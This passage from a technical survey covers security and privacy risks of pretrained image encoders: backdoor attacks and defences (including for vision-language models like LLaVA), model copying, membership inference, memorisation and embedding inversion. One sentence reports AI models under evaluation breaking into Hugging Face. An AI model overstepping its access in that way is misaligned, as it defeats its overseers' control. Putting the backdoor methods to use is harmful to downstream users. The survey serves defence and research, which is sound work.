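The table shows results for ResNet-50 after fine-tuning. In the tissue task, the attacker wants the answer "no tumour", and the test images come from a hospital that isn't in the fine-tuning data. In the aerial task, the attacker wants "parking lot". The usual success rate counts every image with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's answer, including images for which that answer is correct. The flip rate counts only images from other categories whose answer changes to the attacker's.

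| Attack | Tissue, usual rate | Tissue, flip rate | Aerial, usual rate | Aerial, flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.9% | 71.8% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 88.3% | 63.3% | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| FAB | 87.8% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Latent Backdoor | 57.0% | 1.9% | 5.4% | 0.1% |

The usual measure of attack success can be very misleading. Latent Backdoor scored 57% on tissue images while changing hardly any answers, because the attack aimed for the answer "no tumour" and many of the images really showed none. The new attack has a clear lead over Hibernated Backdoor on aerial images, but on tissue images its lead is small compared with the variation between runs.

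The attacker still has to anticipate the kind of task and the target category, and needs a small set of suitable images. Jin and colleagues don't claim the attack works on unrelated tasks. The attack was less successful on CLIP than on ResNet-50, probably because clean fine-tuning changes CLIP's features more.

Of the seven defences tested, including DECREE and MIMIC, six were unreliable because they left the backdoor in place, greatly reduced the encoder's usefulness or failed once the user fine-tuned it. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired the backdoor, but it works only for CLIP. A user who plans to fine-tune a downloaded encoder should therefore test the finished system as well as the encoder.

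### Vision-language models and checks on each picture

A multimodal language model that uses a tampered encoder receives misleading patch tokens for any image with the trigger, and it may have no other information about the image. Attackers who can alter only the image find it hard to make all its patch tokens match those of a different image. Tampering with the encoder could remove that difficulty, because the altered weights can produce the misleading tokens.

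*The Platonic Defense* lists several existing attacks designed for CLIP, whose image encoder is a common component of multimodal models.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests a defence on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, as well as on CLIP and other encoders. The defence checks each picture as it arrives instead of checking the encoder in advance. It clusters the picture's embeddings, treating a single cluster as clean and more than one as a sign of a backdoor. It needs only the encoder and the picture. *BackdoorIDS* reports better results than earlier methods on classification and captioning.

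*DEFUSE* also checks individual pictures. It reconstructs each picture from the suspect encoder's embedding and compares the meaning of the reconstruction with that of the original. If a white square on a picture of a ship makes the encoder give it the embedding of a truck, the reconstruction should show a truck, and the mismatch reveals the backdoor. This method requires more from the user, who needs a public image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a second encoder such as DINOv2 and a large set of internet images. The user also has to trust the second encoder, since tampering there could hide the mismatch.

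These checks suit a company that can't retrain an encoder or obtain its pretraining data. But they add computation for every picture, while a scan like DECREE's runs once.

### What a user can verify

A good score on the user's own test images is almost no evidence that an encoder lacks a backdoor, because these attacks are designed to preserve accuracy. It is easier to verify where the file came from than to detect a backdoor.

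The first step is to download the encoder from its developer's official account. The user can then compare the file's checksum with the one the developer published. A checksum such as SHA-256 is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. If the checksums match, the file is the one the developer released. This protects against BadEncoder's second attacker, who republishes an altered copy.

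Someone who takes over the download page could replace both the file and its checksum, so the checksum should come from a separate source, such as the developer's own website. A digital signature gives better protection because an attacker who controls only the download page can't forge it. The developer creates the signature with a secret key, and users verify it with a matching public key. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said that its container images and published packages were clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

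Many people publish encoders in other file formats, or with less precise weights to save memory. These files don't match the original checksum even when nobody has tampered with them, so it's safer to download the official file and convert it oneself.

Many older PyTorch weight files pose a separate risk because they use Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program loads the file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, but it can't prevent a backdoor in the encoder, because the backdoor is part of those numbers. Some models also come with their own Python code, which users should inspect before running.

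None of these checks helps if the developer is dishonest or unknowingly trained on planted images. A valid signature proves only that the developer released the encoder, so the user also needs to test how it behaves. One simple test is to add the same patch to many unrelated pictures and measure how similar their embeddings become. A jump like the one from 0.24 to 0.99 would be a strong warning. Testing patches by hand finds only triggers close to the ones tried, so it makes sense to run DECREE as well.

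When errors would have serious consequences, a team could run a second encoder from an unrelated developer, with its own head, and have a person review the pictures on which the two systems disagree. A backdoor in one encoder would usually make the two disagree. This check is less reliable if both developers collected the same planted images from the web.

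## What can be copied or recovered from an encoder and its embeddings?

Researchers have shown that outsiders can use an encoder's embeddings to copy the encoder, to tell whether an image was in its training set, and to produce pictures resembling the originals. Most of these tests used small encoders, and embeddings give much weaker evidence of whether an image was in the training set when the encoder was trained on hundreds of millions of images.

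### Copying an encoder from its outputs

Some companies keep their encoder private and charge customers a small fee to convert an image into an embedding. Someone who copies the encoder can avoid the fees or sell a rival service. The copy also helps an attacker prepare altered images that mislead systems built on the original.

An embedding reveals more per query than a class label does. A label from a list of 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits of information. A ResNet-50 encoder returns 2,048 numbers, and a copier can train another model to match each of them. Many of these numbers are correlated, so the advantage is smaller than the difference in size. Embeddings still show how similar each picture is to every other picture the copier has sent, whereas a label shows only that two pictures are both dogs. This kind of copying is essentially distillation, which Meta used to make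 the smaller DINOv3 models, but done without the permission of the original model's owner.

In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied three encoders that companies had developed. The copier in their scenario has some unlabelled pictures but doesn't know the encoder's training images, architecture or training method. The copier queries the encoder once per picture. The table shows the accuracy of heads trained on the original and on the copy.

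| Encoder | Queries | Traffic signs, original | Traffic signs, copy | Clothing, original | Clothing, copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's SimCLR | 64,058 | 75.3% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 89.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 113,000 | 80.5% | 74.5% | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Clarifai's paid service | 5,000 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 89.6% | 88.2% |

Copying Clarifai's encoder cost $16, while training and testing four heads through the paid service cost $931.60. Copying CLIP took 54 hours on one GPU, while training the original took about 256,000 GPU-hours. Copying required few queries because a contrastive encoder gives similar embeddings to an image and to altered versions of it, so a copier can reuse one embedding for many versions.

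The copies may look better than they are, because the tasks were easy and the scores partly reflect the pictures used for copying. In one test on a small encoder, the original scored 80.7% on traffic signs and a copy made with 2,500 queries scored 79.2%. An encoder pretrained on the same 2,500 pictures, without querying the original, scored 71.4%. On house numbers, copies of three small encoders beat the originals by 15 to 17 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that the copier's pictures suited that task better than the original training images did.

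Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) got similar results in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. They used 9,000 queries to copy an encoder trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.9%, only slightly below the original's 79.0%. The queries were CIFAR-10 test images, which favours the copier. They also copied an ImageNet encoder with 200,000 queries, and the copy's accuracy on clothing images was 90.5%, compared with 91.9% for the original.

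Both studies tested convolutional networks on simple classification, so they don't show that a copy would keep the dense features that are DINOv3's main strength. Authorised distillation is better evidence of what a copy could keep, since EUPE also did well on dense tasks in its developers' tests.

That kind of copying could need far more queries. At Clarifai's price of $3.20 per 1,000 queries, one embedding for each of DINOv3's 1.7 billion training images would cost about $5.4 million. Someone who already had the recipe and the images could repeat DINOv3's main training run for about $184,000, assuming $3 per GPU-hour.

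### Defences and proof of ownership

A provider can make its embeddings less precise, but this may hurt customers more than copiers. When Liu and colleagues rounded each number in the embeddings to one decimal place, customers' accuracy on traffic signs fell from 75.0% to 66.3%, while a copy of the encoder still reached 75.1%. Keeping only the 10 largest of the 512 numbers in each embedding reduced customers' accuracy to 48.7% and the copy's to 63.4%.

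Adding disturbances designed to spoil the copy's training worked better in some settings. For one encoder, this lowered the copy's accuracy from 79.4% to 56.5%, but it also lowered customers' accuracy from 80.7% to 70.8%. Few customers would accept a ten-point loss, and the provider in this test knew exactly how the copier would train. Liu and colleagues consider all three defences insufficient.

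Another defence is proof of work, which requires each customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read the answer. The puzzles get harder when the customer's queries look unusual. Dziedzic and colleagues examined this and four other defences designed for classifiers, and concluded that the existing versions were inadequate for encoders and hard to adapt.

A watermark is meant to let a model's owner prove that it was copied. The owner trains some unusual behaviour into the model, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor, and later looks for that behaviour in a suspected copy. Some ownership tests rely on labels, which an encoder doesn't output. An encoder's watermark must also survive the copying. Backdoors can survive simple imitation, so a watermark might too, but a copier might remove it with a repair method like MIMIC.

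*Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pretrained Models* (2025) gives dataset owners a way to test whether an encoder was trained on their data. The encoder gives altered versions of a training image more similar embeddings than altered versions of an unfamiliar image, and the similarities between different training images vary less. The test can reveal unauthorised use of private images. With public images, it can't distinguish a copied encoder from one trained independently on the same images.

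The owner can also keep a detailed record of how the weights changed during training, which a copier would find hard to produce. Dziedzic and colleagues think owners could apply this method, called proof-of-learning, to self-supervised encoders immediately.

None of this protects an encoder that anyone can download. *DINOv2* (2023) was released with its code and pretrained models under the Apache 2.0 licence, so nobody has to buy its embeddings to reproduce it. Disputes over open encoders are more likely to be about licence terms, such as the ban on commercial use of the original MAE weights. Comparing weights would expose an unmodified copy, but fine-tuning or distillation makes the comparison harder.

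Copying remains a concern for private encoders adapted from public ones. A laboratory might continue DINOv3's training on its own microscope images and sell access to the resulting encoder. Someone copying that encoder could start from the same public weights and would only have to learn what the laboratory added, which is probably easier than copying a whole encoder.

### Was this picture in the training set?

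Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular image was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained an encoder only on patients with one disease, learning that a person's scan was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis. The same test can help people find out whether their images were used without permission, and *EncoderMI* (2021) proposes it for this purpose too.

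*EncoderMI* measures how similar a contrastive encoder's embeddings are for altered versions of an image. The similarity tends to be higher for images the encoder has trained on. Stopping training earlier reduces this difference, but *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) notes that it also makes the encoder less accurate on downstream tasks.

Masked encoders need a different test because they aren't trained for agreement between views. *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling* (2024) hides part of an image and compares the model's reconstruction with the original. A close match suggests the image was in the training set. The test requires a decoder, which a developer may not release with the encoder.

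In *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder*, Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025) found that an encoder's embedding of part of an object, such as a dog's muzzle, stands out more clearly against the rest of the image if that image was in the training set. Their test needs only the encoder's outputs and works on MAE, DINO and MoCo, whereas *EncoderMI*'s test failed on masked encoders. But in the default setting, the attacker already has part of the training set, for example half. An early version of the test tended to do no better than guessing on MoCo when they scaled it up, so they redesigned it.

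### What happens with hundreds of millions of images?

A fair membership test has to compare training images with similar images from outside the training set. If the training images are web photographs with blurred faces and the others show visible faces, a program could separate the two groups without learning anything about the encoder. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, argues that most earlier successes on CLIP have this kind of flaw or used encoders with small training sets. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large Scale Multi Modal Models* (2023), for example, reported more than 75% accuracy with a simple method.

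Gomez trained CLIP models on 4 million, 40 million and 400 million image-text pairs and held out other pairs from the same source. Tests for identifying the training pairs were scored by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training pair above a random held-out pair, so guessing scores 50%. A test based on the similarity between image and caption reached 94% with 4 million training pairs, but every published method fell to about 51% with 400 million.

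The explanation is that each pair has less influence on the network when there are more of them. If Δ is the average difference in similarity between training pairs and outside pairs, Gomez's analysis gives

Δ ≤ c · T/N

AUC = Φ(Δ / (√2 · σ))

where T is the number of passes through the data, N is the number of pairs, c is a constant, σ is the spread of the similarities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 94% means that Δ/(√2 · σ) is about 1.55. With 100 times as much data, it falls to about 0.016, which gives an AUC of 50.6%, very close to the measured 51%. The published proof is only a sketch, and one step appears to treat the effect of a single pair as the whole change in the network's weights. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

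The result applies only to tests that compare whole images with captions. It doesn't cover tests that look for a memorised face or a rare word, or a test Gomez describes that uses the model's loss and gradients. Gomez reports that this test does better than the earlier methods. It requires access to the model's weights, so it matters for open encoders, whose weights anyone can examine.

CLIP isn't an image-only encoder, but dataset size probably has the same effect on encoders that are. DINOv3's training repeated ImageNet's pictures about 150 times as often as most of its other pictures. If the signal grows in proportion to the number of passes, as the formula suggests, it would be about 150 times as strong for ImageNet's pictures. Meta has disclosed that it used ImageNet, so detecting those pictures would reveal little. It would be more worrying if a developer repeated a small private collection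 this often.

### When a background reveals the object

An encoder can also retain details of a particular training image. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) gave an encoder only part of a training image's background, such as a patch of water, and looked up public images with similar embeddings. If those images show black swans, the full training image probably does too.

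An encoder can guess correctly without having memorised the image, because many pictures of water contain birds. Meehan and colleagues therefore trained two encoders on separate parts of ImageNet. Only one had seen the test images, so its extra accuracy indicates memorisation. The déjà vu score is this difference in accuracy, measured on the fifth of the images about which each encoder is most confident.

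When VICReg was trained on 300,000 images, the score rose from less than 10 points after 250 epochs to more than 30 after 1,000. Among the most confident 1% of guesses, nearly 95% were correct. Meehan and colleagues estimate that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training images in this way. The encoder could sometimes be used to identify the right species of badger from the background alone, although ImageNet puts European and American badgers in the same category.

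The usual check for overfitting, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images, would not have revealed this memorisation. The gap changed by only a few points after 250 epochs, while memorisation kept growing. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images hardly changed the déjà vu score.

Scores ranged from 8.0 to 33.2 depending on the training method. VICReg and Barlow Twins, another joint-embedding method, scored highest, while SimCLR and BYOL scored lowest among the self-supervised methods. Most of these scores use the output of a small extra network that developers usually discard after training. Scores were lower with the encoder's own output, but Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from it.

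*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to released encoders by replacing the second encoder with a classifier that learns which objects usually appear with which backgrounds. The released VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO encoders had memorised some specific images, but less than versions trained on 300,000 images had, and DINO had memorised much less than the other two. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think the released encoders memorised less because their training set was larger. That doesn't fit easily with the 2023 result on dataset size, though the released encoders had trained on far more than 500,000 images.

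The new test is better at estimating averages than at deciding about a single image. Different ways of measuring the normal link between background and object agreed on only about 40% of images. The study also doesn't cover DINOv2 or DINOv3.

Whether masked autoencoders memorise more than joint-embedding encoders depends on the measure. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) found much higher déjà vu scores for MAE than for other self-supervised methods, but its own measure, SSLMem, gave MAE lower scores than the others. The paper suggests that heavy masking creates strong links between background fragments and objects, which the déjà vu test detects. MAE is trained to predict hidden parts of an image from visible ones, so a high score on that test is unsurprising and doesn't establish that MAE is the greater privacy risk overall.

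### Reuse and possible remedies

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove traces of the pretraining data. When Meehan and colleagues fine-tuned a VICReg encoder on its original training images, the déjà vu score fell at first, then rose almost to its old level after 20 epochs. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) shows that someone with access only to a fine-tuned model can sometimes infer which images were in the pretraining set. A downstream team that shares its model can therefore leak information about images it has never seen.

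Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one image can influence training, but it usually reduces accuracy. There is less agreement about milder remedies. *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) found that models trained on captions also retain individual objects from their training images. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports that the 2024 study's remedies made the model less useful, while its own remedies reduced memorisation without hurting performance. The two studies measure memorisation differently, so the second result doesn't refute the first.

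### Turning an embedding back into a picture

An intruder who steals a database of embeddings may try to reconstruct the original images, and the difficulty depends on what the database contains. A class token is much smaller than a photograph, so it generally can't determine the exact picture, but it may still reveal private information. At 16 bits per number, a ViT-Large's class token takes up 2,048 bytes, enough to store a page of about 2,000 characters. Encoders aren't trained to store text this way, and DINOv3's difficulty with written characters suggests that its class token wouldn't preserve a whole document.

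Patch tokens are a much greater risk because they hold far more information. Representation autoencoders, which are designed to generate images, already turn DINOv2's patch tokens back into pictures. A company storing these tokens should assume that an intruder could train a similar decoder.

Summary vectors also reveal a lot about images. In 2023, Meehan and colleagues used an image generator to recover details such as an object's colour and orientation from self-supervised embeddings. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) recovered the DINO and CLIP embeddings of a downstream team's training images from the head the team had trained on them, then converted those embeddings into images. So even a team that never shares its embeddings may reveal something about its images by releasing a head.

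Images used to be harder to recover from the features of deeper layers. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) reports that modern diffusion models make it possible to recover images from much deeper layers than before, because these models have learned what realistic pictures look like. This affects systems in which a phone runs the first part of a network and sends the resulting features to a server.

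The generator's training also makes its reconstructions easy to misread. If an embedding records only that a picture shows a dark-haired woman outdoors, the generator can still produce a sharp, convincing face that belongs to nobody in the database. To show that an attack recovers identity, researchers should check whether an independent face-recognition system matches the rebuilt face to the right person among many similar candidates. For a document, they should count the correct characters. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* names private users' faces as a risk, but results from a network trained to recognise faces wouldn't necessarily apply to DINOv3 or MAE.

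The choice among current encoders may make some difference to how easily images can be reconstructed. *TrustCLIP* (2026) says that this is easier from CLIP embeddings than from self-supervised ones. Researchers usually test defences by checking whether a classifier can still predict a sensitive attribute from the embedding. *TrustCLIP* criticises this test because a diffusion model can still produce a revealing picture from an embedding that passes it. It therefore trains its features to make such reconstructions fail, though a stronger generator could still do better than the one used in training.

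Adding random noise is a simpler defence, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) removes much of the noise from a text embedding before reconstructing the text. On one model, it scored 0.77 out of 1 for recovering the right words, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method trained on noisy embeddings. Image embeddings may behave differently, but a company can't assume noise protects them without testing them against an attacker who tries to remove it.

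### Keeping embeddings in place of images

Embeddings would still reveal information about photographs even if nobody could reconstruct the pictures, so a company can't make its database anonymous just by deleting the photographs and keeping the embeddings. Someone who already has a photograph can run it through the same public encoder and check whether the database contains a match. Embeddings are also designed to let small heads extract information from them, so an intruder can train a head to predict something the company never meant to disclose, such as the type of home in a picture.

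It is therefore safest to give embeddings the same encryption and access rules as the images they came from. When a person asks a company to delete a photograph, the company should delete its embedding too. A company that needs only image search can keep one summary vector per picture and discard the patch tokens, which leaves much less to recover.

If the encoder is private, the company should also avoid storing images together with their embeddings. A thief who took both could use the pairs to train a copy of the encoder without querying the service.
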